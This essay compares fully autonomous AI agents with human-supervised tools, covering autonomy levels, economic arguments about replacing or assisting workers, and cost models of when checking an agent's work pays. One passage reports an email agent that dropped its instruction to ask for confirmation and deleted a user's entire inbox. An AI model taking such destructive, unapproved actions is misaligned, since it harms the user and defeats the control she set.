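# Fully Autonomous AI Agents or Human-Supervised Tools in the Near Term

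## What separates an autonomous agent from a supervised tool

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which produces text in response to text) that works in a loop. It chooses an action, uses software to carry it out, reads the result and chooses again, until it judges the task finished. Agents can now write and test programs, fill in spreadsheets, search company files and send email with little or no human help. People disagree about what will and should happen over roughly the next one to five years. Some expect agents to replace people at much of the work now done on computers, and welcome it. Others think agents will and should remain supervised tools, meaning AI systems whose work a person directs, approves or checks before it takes effect.

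Companies use the word "agent" loosely. *Building effective agents*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, the programmer sets the sequence of steps in advance, while in an agent the model picks its own steps and tools as it goes. A program that translates every incoming invoice and files it in a folder is a workflow, even if a language model does the translating. Agents cost more and their errors can compound, so Anthropic recommends them for problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take.

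### One office task, done three ways

Suppose an accountant asks an agent to check November's bank statement against the company's ledger. The agent has to match 300 payments to ledger entries, correct any errors in the ledger, and email suppliers about anything that needs settling.

The model cannot open a file by itself. It receives a text containing the accountant's instructions, a list of available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far, and it replies with a short formatted request, such as one to open the November statement. Ordinary software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and runs the model again on the updated record, which serves as the agent's working memory. Many products also keep notes between tasks, so a correction in November can still affect the work in December. The surrounding software also controls permissions. This agent may read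 the statement, write to the ledger and send email, but it has no access to other employees' inboxes. The loop ends when the model replies with a finished answer instead of another request, or when it reaches a limit the programmer set, such as a maximum number of rounds.

The agent matches 299 payments. The remaining one is a second payment of $4,800 to a supplier that has only one invoice in the ledger. The agent concludes that the company paid twice and prepares an entry recording that the supplier owes it $4,800. The entry is wrong, because the supplier made two deliveries and the second invoice is in a colleague's inbox.

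In the first version, the software stops before every action and asks the accountant to approve it. She remembers the second delivery and refuses the entry. Her refusal is an intervention, a point at which a person corrects, redirects or takes over from an agent. By then she has also had to approve dozens of harmless requests, and she might have finished sooner without the agent.

In the second version she checks only the result. The agent works alone for ten minutes and hands her a draft ledger and a draft email. If she reads the list of corrections, she will probably notice the false one. If she only compares totals, she won't, because the false entry makes the ledger agree with the bank to the cent. (The accounting team in OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) built an agent for this sort of month-end work, and it hands reviewers the underlying inputs as well as the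 control totals. Here only the inputs would help.)

In the third version, nobody checks what the agent does. It starts on schedule on the first of the month, posts the entry and emails the supplier to ask for the money back. The company finds out when the supplier phones, or at the annual audit, or never.

Commercial products offer settings close to these. The browser version of Claude lets the user approve every action, turn approvals off, or choose a middle mode in which an automatic check reviews each action, blocks what it classes as unsafe and pauses for the user when needed. The middle mode differs from the accountant's second version because a machine does most of the checking, and does it during the work. Users can also choose different settings for different types of action. Dartmouth's guide to using an office agent, *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, recommends manual approval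 for anything hard to undo, such as sending a message or making a purchase. Under that rule, the accountant could leave the matching to the agent and approve the email herself.

### Capability, autonomy and permission

All three versions of the accounting agent had the same capability, meaning what an agent can do when someone lets it try, and the same permissions, meaning what the surrounding software lets it read and change. They differed only in autonomy, meaning how far the agent proceeded without a person directing, approving or checking its steps. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, a user can change the level of autonomy during a session with one keystroke.

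People easily confuse an agent's permissions with its autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, illustrate the difference with two imaginary agents. One has only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. The other has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback. The calculator agent has more autonomy, even though it can do far less. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) turns this distinction into rules for software. Under these rules, an agent may have permission to take part in a payment but still have to wait for a person to confirm it.

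An instruction to the model is a third kind of safeguard, and a weaker one. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had told her agent to ask for confirmation before acting on her email. This worked for weeks on a test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent lost the instruction and deleted everything. Her rule was only text in the model's input, so it held only as long as the model followed it. A block on deletion in the surrounding software would not have depended on the model.

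Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from capability. That seems right, but capability limits which decisions are sensible, as their proposed method for measuring autonomy illustrates. In this "assisted evaluation", testers first run an agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, they run it again with a person who only approves or rejects actions, then with a person who also gives advice, and so on until it passes. The agent's autonomy level depends on the least help it needs to pass. An agent that passes without help would get the highest level, even if its developer makes it ask before every click. So the test measures how much autonomy an agent can sustain at a given standard, while the definition concerns how much autonomy its designers give it. Much of the dispute is about how closely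 the autonomy designers give an agent should match what it can sustain.

### Five levels, defined by what the user does

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work through the levels of driving automation. For AI agents, it adopts Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, which names each level after the role left to the user.

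| Level | User's role | How the work goes | Examples as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can edit the agent's work or take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for knowledge and preferences | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot's agent |
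| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when stuck or before a risky action | Devin (a coding agent), Manus |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its logs or switch it off | The AI Scientist, Voyager (both research systems) |

To show that the levels don't depend on the model, Feng and colleagues give the same imaginary agent the same request at all five levels, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At L1 the user opens a browser and the agent suggests search terms. At L2 the two divide the reading and data analysis between them. L3 and L4 differ more subtly, in that before writing the report, an L3 agent might ask the user what it should contain, whereas an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it. At L5 the user sends the request and receives a finished report.

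Newer products are harder to place in one row. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI introduced in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), can stay on a project for hours and run scheduled tasks while the user is away. The user decides what it may access, when it should check in and which actions need approval. Depending on those choices, it behaves like an L3 or an L4 agent. It doesn't reach L5 because the user can still redirect it, whereas L5 in the strict sense leaves the user no control except an off switch. Hardly any commercial product meets that condition. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of competing definitions, fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, though one of the scales it collects reserves the top level for a system that can perform every task without oversight.

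Role names can refer to the AI instead of the user. On another scale in that compendium, the AI is the consultant and acts only when a human calls on it, so "consultant" is near the bottom. The five levels also describe only the user's part while the work is going on, not what happens afterwards. In the accountant's second version, the agent ran without interruption, as an L4 or L5 agent would, but it was still a supervised tool because nothing took effect until she accepted it.

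### Automating a task, augmenting a job

Automation means using AI to do a task that a person did before. In augmentation, a person still does the task, but AI helps them do it better, faster or more widely. People often apply the two words to whole occupations, which causes confusion because a job consists of several tasks.

If checking the bank statement takes the accountant two days of a twenty-day working month and an agent takes over all of it, that task is automated. Her job is augmented, because she has two more days for the rest of her work, such as deciding how hard to press a customer who pays late or explaining to managers why costs rose. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Work cut the month-end close and forecasting in its own finance department from days to hours, and that staff spend the time explaining the forecast and advising on it. OpenAI sells this product, and its account gives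 no figures on staffing. Programming seems to be further along in the same direction. When asked in November whether the field will still need experienced engineers, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) answered that typing out the code is the one responsibility that is fading. Engineers still decide what is worth building, weigh the trade-offs and make sure the result is secure.

Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Goldman that what an agent can do differs from what an employer hires a person to do, and that forecasts of AI soon automating all knowledge work tend to define jobs very narrowly. This is a good reason not to read a list of automated tasks as a list of lost jobs. But automating part of a job can still reduce the number of people needed. If ten accountants each save a tenth of their time, nine can do the work that used to take ten, and whether the company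 keeps the tenth accountant depends on whether it has more accounting worth doing. The set of tasks left to people can also keep shrinking as agents take over more of them.

### From Auto-GPT to the agents of late 2026

The first agents to attract wide attention worked without supervision, but they worked badly. In late March 2023, the developer Toran Bruce Richards launched Auto-GPT. According to VentureBeat, it connected OpenAI's GPT-4 model to the internet and a memory, and called the model repeatedly without a person prompting each step. A similar program, BabyAGI, appeared at about the same time. According to Fortune (2023), BabyAGI could create and run a content marketing business. A Tom's Hardware reviewer who tried both programs that April found no practical use that they handled well.

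*Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), from the newsletter Understanding AI, offers a plausible diagnosis. GPT-4 had learned mainly by imitating human writing. A small early error put it in a situation that its training text rarely covered, which made further errors more likely, and the program drifted further off course with every step. By the end of 2023, most users had given up on both programs. Programmers kept using L1 coding assistants, which suggest the next few lines for a person to accept or reject while typing.

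During 2024, AI companies put a growing share of their training budgets into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. This gives the model practice at recovering from its own mistakes. From the second half of that year, tools appeared that could build a working app from a single request or complete a substantial programming job. In November 2025, coding agents went from "often-work to mostly-work", according to Willison's *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026). The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quoted in February 2026, said that coding agents basically did not work before December and basically have worked since. Both men were describing their own experience as heavy users, not measured results.

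People began to argue widely about supervision around the same time, as OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers around the clock, became popular. Goldman discussed Yue's deleted inbox alongside a post by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who wrote that his agent did eight hours of work while he slept. Over the following months, OpenAI turned its coding agent into products for general office work, and in September Willison said that Anthropic's Claude app seemed to be changing in the same way. By late November, he had counted three separate jumps in the ability of models and coding agents within twelve months.

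The agents of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Researchers use benchmark tests to estimate an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it is predicted to complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of eight hours is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours. The time horizon does not measure how long the agent itself can run.

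### Where the two sides differ

Nearly everyone agrees that agents can do such work some of the time. They disagree about how often an agent makes an error like the $4,800 one, whether longer tasks make such errors much more likely, and how much checking costs. The accountant's review of the draft was worthwhile only if it took less time than doing the reconciliation herself, or prevented losses greater than its cost. Yoav Shoham, a former principal scientist at Google, told Goldman in February 2026 that for most real business processes, the work of making agents reliable often outweighs the benefit. Agents have improved a good deal since then. If they quickly become more reliable while checking stays slow and expensive, people will have strong reasons to stop checking, but close supervision could last much longer if agents also make checking cheaper.

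Better measurements could narrow all of those disagreements, but they would not settle what is desirable. Feng and colleagues note that a person may want to do a task that an agent could do perfectly well, because people learn a skill by doing it. They also note that when no person is involved in the work, it can be unclear who is responsible for a mistake. For example, an accountant who never reconciles an account may not be able to tell when the agent has done it wrong, and someone still has to sign the accounts.

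## The arguments for replacing workers and for assisting them

The economic case for replacing workers begins with the scarcity of human time. Suppose an agent does an hour's bookkeeping in one minute, and a person needs six minutes to check it. One person can check ten jobs an hour. A faster agent won't raise that number, because checking already fills the hour. If nobody checks, output depends only on how many copies of the agent the company pays to run.

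Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, illustrate the same limit with housework. A person has to be in the room to use a vacuum cleaner, however good it is, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. The three write for Mechanize, a company that wants to supply training environments for AI agents. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* describes the company's larger goal as a fully automated economy. The three therefore have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

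The arithmetic is right, but extra output is only a gain if the unchecked work is good enough. An accounts department that posts ten times as many entries, some of them like the false $4,800 one, may end up worse off. How good the work has to be depends on what would have happened without the agent. According to Mint's *Beyond the Hype*, produced in partnership with the software company Salesforce, Salesforce used an agent to pursue sales leads that scored too low for staff to follow up, and closed several million dollars of deals. Nobody was going to call those leads, so the agent could fail with most of them and still be worth running, and it took no task away from anyone.

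### Is full automation inevitable, and would it be good?

Barnett and colleagues go further and deny that society can choose between agents that replace people and tools that help them. Their argument has three premises:

- Inventions arrive once their prerequisites exist. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, on different continents, found the same process for smelting aluminum in the same year, 1886.
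- Attempts to suppress a technology fail when it offers a large, quick advantage that nothing else can provide. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop them. The United States could restrict nuclear power because it had coal and gas.
- Agents that need no human help offer an advantage of this kind, because they remove the limit set by human time.

They argue that somebody will therefore build such agents, and that a country that chooses not to will fall behind. They concede that AI will assist people in the short run, because its abilities are still limited.

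That concession makes the argument much weaker for the next one to five years, because knowing where technology will eventually end up does little to help an employer decide what to deploy next spring. Critics also dispute the long-run claim. *Human agency at stake*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, reports one critic's view that technological paths diverge instead of converging. The essay itself accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this inevitability is what curtails human agency. *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments* objects more generally that nobody can see the future of AI well enough to reason backwards from it.

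The nuclear comparison suggests a more useful test than either objection. Barnett and colleagues say societies can restrain a technology that has a close substitute at a similar price. The closest substitute for an autonomous agent is the same agent with a person checking its work. If checking is cheap, societies lose little by restraining autonomous agents, and the inevitability argument is weak. But if checking uses up most of the gain, Barnett and colleagues are probably right that competitors won't hold back for long.

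People can agree that this pressure exists without welcoming its result. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which is adapted from a Harvard lecture and gives its author's own views, describes a company whose AI systems research, negotiate and invest better than people can, even people who use AI. If human involvement only slows that company down, its managers have a powerful reason to withdraw. The lecturer treats this as a danger because, if every company did the same, markets might come to serve machines as much as people.

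Barnett and colleagues therefore need a separate argument that full automation is good. They expect enormous material wealth, cures that could lengthen billions of lives, and rapid invention once machines do the research. On this view, every year of delay leads to preventable deaths, which is a serious argument if the premises hold. But they say almost nothing about how people who can no longer earn a living by working would get a share of the wealth.

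### The Turing Trap

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson centers his case for assistance on that problem. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) is named after Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine tries to answer questions so much like a person that nobody can tell the difference. Brynjolfsson argues that machines built to imitate people become substitutes for them. Machines that let people do things they never could before are complements, so an employer needs both the machine and the worker. Workers can insist on a share of the income and a voice in decisions only while an employer needs them.

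Brynjolfsson acknowledges that a fully automated economy could still share its wealth widely. But the recipients would depend on whoever controlled the machines, and could do little if those people changed their minds. This dependence is the trap he describes, and it is hard to undo because concentrated wealth also tends to bring concentrated political power. He thinks moving knowledge from people to machines makes the trap worse, because a company can own and copy know-how once it is digital, whereas an experienced employee takes hers with her when she resigns.

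One reply is that governments could tax the owners and pay everyone else. Brynjolfsson answers with the history of free trade. Economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners went back on the deal once they were richer and more powerful. This is only one precedent, and people without jobs could still vote. In many countries, retired people get fairly good support from the government even though they can't threaten to stop working. The argument for the trap is therefore most convincing where wealth can override elections. Brynjolfsson gives reasons to fear this but doesn't show that it must happen.

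He also argues that imitation creates less value. If Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bleeding the sick, the Greeks would have had unlimited leisure and clay pots but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, and about 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

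This argument is weaker against Barnett and colleagues than against someone who only wants cheaper clerical work. Daedalus's machines could not invent anything, while Barnett and colleagues want to automate invention too. If they succeed, machines might produce the new medicine themselves. People would then be richer than the thought experiment suggests, but their bargaining position would be even worse.

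Brynjolfsson wants to remove incentives that push technology too far towards automation, without slowing it down. Engineers like to copy human abilities because they already know the task is possible. Managers can replace a person with a machine without reorganizing anything else. In 2021 the top US federal tax rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains. Business Today's *The AI hiring crisis* reports that he has more recently said many executives still judge AI by how many jobs it cuts, because those savings are easy to measure.

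### Why helping workers may not raise their pay

Assistance can also reduce the number of workers a company needs, as with the ten accountants who each save a tenth of their time. It can reduce pay too. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) share Brynjolfsson's aim but don't think making people more productive is enough to achieve it. They argue that pay depends largely on expertise that is both needed and scarce. American air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000. Both jobs protect lives, but almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in three days.

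They sort technologies by what happens to the value of workers' expertise:

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Good for workers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall | Unclear |
| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Falls | No |
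| Expertise-leveling | A clip-on sensor lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a lab | Rises for newcomers, may fall for those who already had the skill | Unclear |
| New task-creating | Fiber optics and computer networks, which need specialist installers | Rises | Yes |

An electrician with an electric wire stripper finishes each job sooner. If cheaper installation attracts many more orders, electricians may earn more. If it doesn't, the price of their work can fall faster than their output rises, and they earn less even though no robot has replaced them. Both outcomes have precedents. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, and demand for flights grew so much that airlines needed more pilots. Ride-hailing apps opened taxi driving to people who didn't know the streets. The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by about 60 percent between 2000 and 2018,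 while their earnings fell relative to the average.

People therefore use "augmentation" in two senses. In the ordinary sense, a person does the same task better or faster with a machine's help. Brynjolfsson mostly means that machines let people do new things, which is close to the last row of the table. His argument about bargaining power works for the second sense but only sometimes for the first.

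The economist Gans argues in *WTF is pro worker AI* that this framework contains a paradox. Technology that gives more people an ability also makes that ability less scarce, so it cannot easily both spread expertise and raise its price. Schools also make abilities less scarce. When few people could read, those who could did very well, and universal education ended their advantage, yet nobody calls education bad for workers. Part of this objection is mistaken, because Acemoglu and colleagues call such technologies mixed rather than bad and list the benefits to newcomers.

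Gans also doubts that anyone can tell in advance which row a tool belongs in, and this objection is harder to answer. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves give the example of an AI system that shows a teacher what each pupil is struggling with. Schools might respond by hiring more teachers, or they might use the tool to let less trained people do the teaching. Gans would rather economists identify market failures and correct them. Acemoglu and colleagues do suggest one possible failure. A firm whose specialists earn high wages may automate their work to weaken their position, even if total output falls. If that is common, it justifies action without having to classify each tool.

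### Imperfect machines and the risks of giving up control

Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that AI suits assistance better because it makes mistakes. They say a tool that works alone must be nearly flawless, whereas a stethoscope only has to improve the doctor's judgment. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to AI, because a stethoscope gives the doctor a sound to interpret, while an agent may deliver a finished ledger with a plausible error in it. Using an imperfect agent this way is only safe if the person notices the error. The claim that a tool working alone must be nearly flawless is also too strong, as the Salesforce leads illustrate, since employers don't demand near-flawless work from people either.

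Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* mainly that the risks to people increase as users give up more control to an agent. They conclude that developers should avoid fully autonomous agents for safety reasons, and that semi-autonomous ones, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit. How much better depends on the task, the degree of autonomy and the kind of human involvement.

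The paper uses "fully autonomous" to mean able to write and run code beyond predefined constraints, which is narrower than its title suggests. The accounting agent that runs every month with nobody checking it would not qualify, because its permissions still limit what it can do, so someone could accept the paper's conclusion and still let that agent replace the accountant.

Their premise applies to her case, but keeping control reduces risk only if a person uses it well, and someone who clicks "approve" on every request is not doing so. More risk is also no reason to refuse autonomy when the benefit grows faster than the risk, and a misdirected sales call can do little harm. The argument is strongest where mistakes are serious and hard to reverse, and where the person checking has information the agent lacks, as with the second delivery.

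### Designing agents for collaboration

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (October 2026), the economist Gabriel Unger and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argue that AI can develop in several directions and that too much research aims at automating all human work. They say researchers mostly aren't trying to build agents that are good at assisting people, and they blame both economic incentives and the intellectual culture of computer science.

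There is some evidence of a tilt toward automation. Constantinides and Quercia (2025) classified 24,758 AI patents from roughly a decade by whether they emphasized automating tasks or involving people, and found that automation dominated. Inventors patent what they think is worth protecting, which may differ from what companies deploy. A count of patents also cannot establish a bias, because that would require showing that the neglected projects were worth more than the ones people chose.

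Unger and Narayanan's proposal is more concrete than most arguments for assisting workers. They want "white-box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions, uncertainties and intermediate work. A white-box accounting agent might have listed "one invoice in the ledger, so I assume one delivery", and the accountant could have corrected that line in seconds. Training such agents requires records of how people work as well as what they produce. Programming has many such records because public code repositories preserve every revision, but law and medicine have few. Unger and Narayanan think engineers would have felt replaced rather than liberated if coding agents had learned to produce only compiled programs, which people cannot read.

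They also want agents fast enough for conversation, because it is hard to think through a problem with an agent that takes twenty minutes to answer each question, even if it is useful for delegated work. Many programmers report that supervising agents has deprived them of the deep concentration they used to enjoy. Some also propose letting people steer the agent continually while it works, instead of the usual pattern of giving an instruction, leaving and coming back to check the result.

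Continual steering may not be the most productive arrangement. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, John Horton and Peyman Shahidi found that grouping an agent's tasks together, with human input at the start and the end, maximizes efficiency. Unger and Narayanan want to move away from a similar pattern. Both could be right, since workers might learn more and enjoy their work more with continual steering, even if they produce somewhat less per hour. Unger and Narayanan's programme could also help those who want to replace workers. They acknowledge that companies already collect records of how people work to train replacements.

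Keeping a person involved also doesn't guarantee that the work is worth having. Neely (2026), in *Centaur or reverse centaur (Asterisk)*, borrows the writer Cory Doctorow's distinction between a centaur, a person whose abilities a machine extends, and a reverse centaur, a person who serves the machine by checking its output and fixing its errors. Neely, who advises companies on AI, thinks that many of them promise to make their staff centaurs but build systems that make them reverse centaurs. An accountant who spends her days approving an agent's entries still has her job, but she may no longer do the work that made her good at it.

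This also affects training. Gulf Times' *Two models for agentic AI* argues that the practice people lose includes making decisions. The Conference Board, a business research group, thinks employers can replace the lost practice. It recommends mentoring, job rotations and supervised work of increasing difficulty, according to IT-Online's *New playbook needed to unlock the value of AI agents* (2026). These cost money now and pay off years later, possibly for a different employer, so most companies probably won't do enough of them unprompted.

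### A test case: customer support

Numbers make it easier to judge whether a system augments workers or replaces them. Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026) cites a peer-reviewed study of 5,172 customer-support workers, in which AI assistance raised issues resolved per hour by an average of 15 percent. Less experienced workers gained the most. At the level of the task, this is augmentation, because a person still handles every issue and resolves more of them per hour.

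In an imaginary support center, 100 people resolve 200 issues an hour. With the same gain, they could resolve 230. If customers still bring only 200, about 87 people are enough. With the same software, the company could dismiss the other 13, let 13 posts lapse as people resign, or keep everyone and have 13 people phone customers who seem about to leave. The Conference Board classifies these as cash savings, avoided future costs and higher-value work, respectively, and counts the last as a gain only if it produces a measurable result.

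Pay could change even if nobody leaves. When novices with AI perform more like veterans, the company has less reason to pay extra for experience, unless it gives the veterans harder cases. If faster answers attract more customers, the company may need all 100 people or even more, whatever its managers intended.

So "augmenting" describes a use more than a technology, though design still narrows the possible uses. A company could let an agent that answers customers and issues refunds by itself run the center overnight without staff, or it could hold the agent's replies for approval. A tool that only suggests replies can't run the center unstaffed. Design also affects how much an assistant helps people. In a simulated hiring experiment reported in Forbes India's *Designing AI that keeps human decision-makers in mind*, Jann Spiess and Bryce McLaughlin had people make 25 decisions each. People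 decided more accurately with an algorithm that offered advice only where they were likely to be unsure or wrong than with a purely predictive algorithm or none. This supports designing assistants around their users, but it doesn't settle whether an employer should use an assistant or an autonomous agent.

Acemoglu and colleagues describe two products that they guess use much the same technology for different purposes. Empowerment Companion advises cleaners on tasks such as removing a grease stain and uses a camera to confirm that the job is done. Amazon's Flex app hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that employers might profit more from Empowerment Companion by using it the way Amazon uses Flex. This makes it hard for a government to subsidize "augmenting AI" as a category. Brynjolfsson concedes that the distinction is clearer in theory than in practice,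 which is partly why he prefers changes to taxes and training over rules about particular technologies.

### The view that the choice is a false one

Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan, who study organizations and business strategy at MIT, think managers should stop asking whether AI should replace workers or assist them. In MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation* (October 2026), they argue that dividing tasks between people and AI made sense when AI helped with one task at a time. Agents can now carry out whole workflows, so they think a company should ask how to redesign the workflow and what new business that would make possible. They recommend choosing a few valuable workflows, preparing employees for new roles, and pursuing growth as aggressively as savings. The support center would then spend less effort deciding who answers which message and more working out what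 it could offer customers if answers were nearly free.

This is sensible advice for a manager, and Brynjolfsson would agree with much of it. He points out that Jeff Bezos gained far more by reinventing the bookshop than he would have by putting robot cashiers in ordinary ones. Barnett and colleagues also call the choice false, but because they think full automation will prevail whatever managers decide.

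However, growth does not determine who benefits. Brynjolfsson imagines two ventures that each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. A company that followed Kellogg and Ramakrishnan's advice about growth could become either one. Under the tax rules Brynjolfsson describes, the one with no employees would owe less tax.

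## Economic models of when supervision pays

Whether it pays to have a person check an agent's work is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a person working alone does a job at cost H. An agent's attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p. A check costs v and catches a share d of the failures, which a person then redoes at cost H. The rest are undetected failures, meaning faulty work that somebody accepts as good, and each one causes a loss L later. The average cost of a job is then:

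- with a check: c + v + (1 − p)dH + (1 − p)(1 − d)L
- without a check: c + (1 − p)L

In a hypothetical example, a job takes a person four hours and costs $400. The agent costs $20. Checking its work takes an hour, costs $100 and catches nine in ten failures.

| Agent's success rate | Checked, L = $2,000 | Unchecked, L = $2,000 | Checked, L = $20,000 | Unchecked, L = $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
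| 50% | $400 | $1,020 | $1,300 | $10,020 |
| 80% | $232 | $420 | $592 | $4,020 |
| 90% | $176 | $220 | $356 | $2,020 |
| 95% | $148 | $120 | $238 | $1,020 |
| 99% | $126 | $40 | $144 | $220 |

When an undetected failure costs $2,000, a supervised agent that succeeds half the time is no cheaper than a person working alone. At an 80 percent success rate, the supervised agent is much cheaper, and above about 93 percent, an unsupervised agent is cheapest. When an undetected failure costs $20,000, the supervised agent isn't cheaper than the person until it succeeds about 88 percent of the time, and the unsupervised agent is cheapest only above about 99.4 percent.

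Subtracting one formula from the other shows that checking pays when v is less than (1 − p)d(L − H). The check catches a failure in (1 − p)d of all jobs, and each catch replaces a loss of L with a repair costing H. The agent's own cost, c, cancels, so a cheaper agent is a reason to use agents more but not to stop checking them.

Cheaper checking makes supervision worthwhile over a wider range of success rates. If the check cost $20 instead of $100, supervised use would beat a person working alone at success rates above about 36 percent, and unsupervised use at rates below about 98.6 percent. The white-box agents that Unger and Narayanan want, which show their sources and assumptions, might make checking cheaper and so prolong supervision for purely commercial reasons.

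### What the small model leaves out

Checkers also reject good work. If the checker wrongly rejects a tenth of the sound jobs and a person redoes them, the threshold for leaving the agent alone falls from about 93 to about 90.5 percent (with the $2,000 loss). A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a checker who rejects everything catches every error. The model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) therefore holds the false-alarm rate fixed. The chance of missing an error then depends on the total evidence from a baseline, the checker's skill applied over a number of inspection steps, and an automated checker. Skill and automation can substitute for each other, but if the automated checker breaks down, a company that has let its people's skill lapse has little left to catch errors with.

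Redoing a failed job may also cost more than H. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) notes that a success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the cases left to people cost more than average. They probably often do, because agents tend to fail on the awkward ones. If redoing each failed job costs $800, supervised use at 80 percent success costs $304 instead of $232.

The small model omits some factors that favor the agent. It assumes the person makes no mistakes. If she makes an undetected error in 2 percent of jobs, and each error costs $20,000, errors add an average of $400 a job and bring the cost of her work to $800. The model also gives no value to speed, although a ledger that is ready today may be worth more than the same ledger next week.

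It also leaves out retries. When the check catches a failure, the company could run the agent again instead of asking a person to redo the job. At 80 percent success and with the $2,000 loss, rerunning the agent until the checker accepts the result lowers the average cost from $232 to about $195. This only works if one failure doesn't make the next attempt more likely to fail. An agent that failed because the second invoice was in a colleague's inbox will fail again for the same reason.

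### Where to put the checks

Most agent work consists of many actions, so a company can review some and not others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the average cost per action under this choice. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, r the cost of reviewing one action and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action. Errors spread through later unreviewed actions, so the harm grows with a, at a rate β. The average cost per action is then (1 − a)r + ah(1 + βa).

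Suppose a review costs $5, the basic harm is $2 and β is 1.5. Reviewing everything costs $5 an action, and so does reviewing nothing, because spreading errors raise the harm from $2 to $5. Reviewing half costs $4.25, the minimum. If errors did not spread, reviewing nothing would be best, at $2. Partial autonomy can therefore be the cheapest choice even when each review costs more than the harm an isolated error would do. The formula is conceptual, and nobody has estimated β from real work.

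It also treats all actions alike, whereas the accountant would rather check the emails than the matching. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) instead describes work as moving between states and sends only chosen states to a person. The cost of oversight then depends on how often a job reaches those states, and the model adds a penalty for each error the agent makes in the others.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models the opposite extreme, in which a person checks only the end of a chain of steps. This model underlies Horton and Shahidi's finding that grouping an agent's tasks together is most efficient. If the steps succeed with probabilities q1, q2 and so on, the chain succeeds with probability q1 × q2 × …. The worker repeats the whole chain until it passes, and each check takes time t, so the average total checking time is t divided by that product.

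Their example has three steps:

| Step | Time for a person alone | Time to instruct and check the AI once | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| C | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is considered separately, a person should do A and B and leave C to the AI, which takes 35.4 units of time in total. The total falls to 15.6 if the AI does all three steps and the person checks only C. This chain of AI steps succeeds only about once in four attempts, but each attempt takes just four units of the person's time. The AI does B even though a person is better at it, because interrupting the chain for B would require another check or more manual work.

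For the same reason, extra checkpoints save time less often than one might expect. Suppose a person can check a chain halfway through as well as at the end, and both checks take equally long. In this model, the extra check saves time only if the success rates of the two halves add up to less than 100 percent. If each half succeeds 80 percent of the time, the person makes about 1.6 checks on average with one checkpoint and 2.5 with two.

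These results depend heavily on the assumption that the final check catches every failure. If it missed one failure in ten, about 22 percent of the results the worker accepted from the three-step chain would be wrong, because she checks so many failed attempts. Demirer and colleagues also assume that failures are independent and that another run of the AI costs nothing. The model fits work where a person can tell at a glance whether the result is right, but it fits the accountant's ledger badly because the false entry makes the totals agree.

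### Does the cost of a success grow exponentially?

Checking an agent's work only once, at the end, becomes very expensive when the task has enough steps. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, argues that the cost of a successful result from an agent grows exponentially with the length of the task, while the cost of human labor grows only linearly. On this view, there is a sharp limit to the length of task worth giving an agent, and cheaper computing barely raises it.

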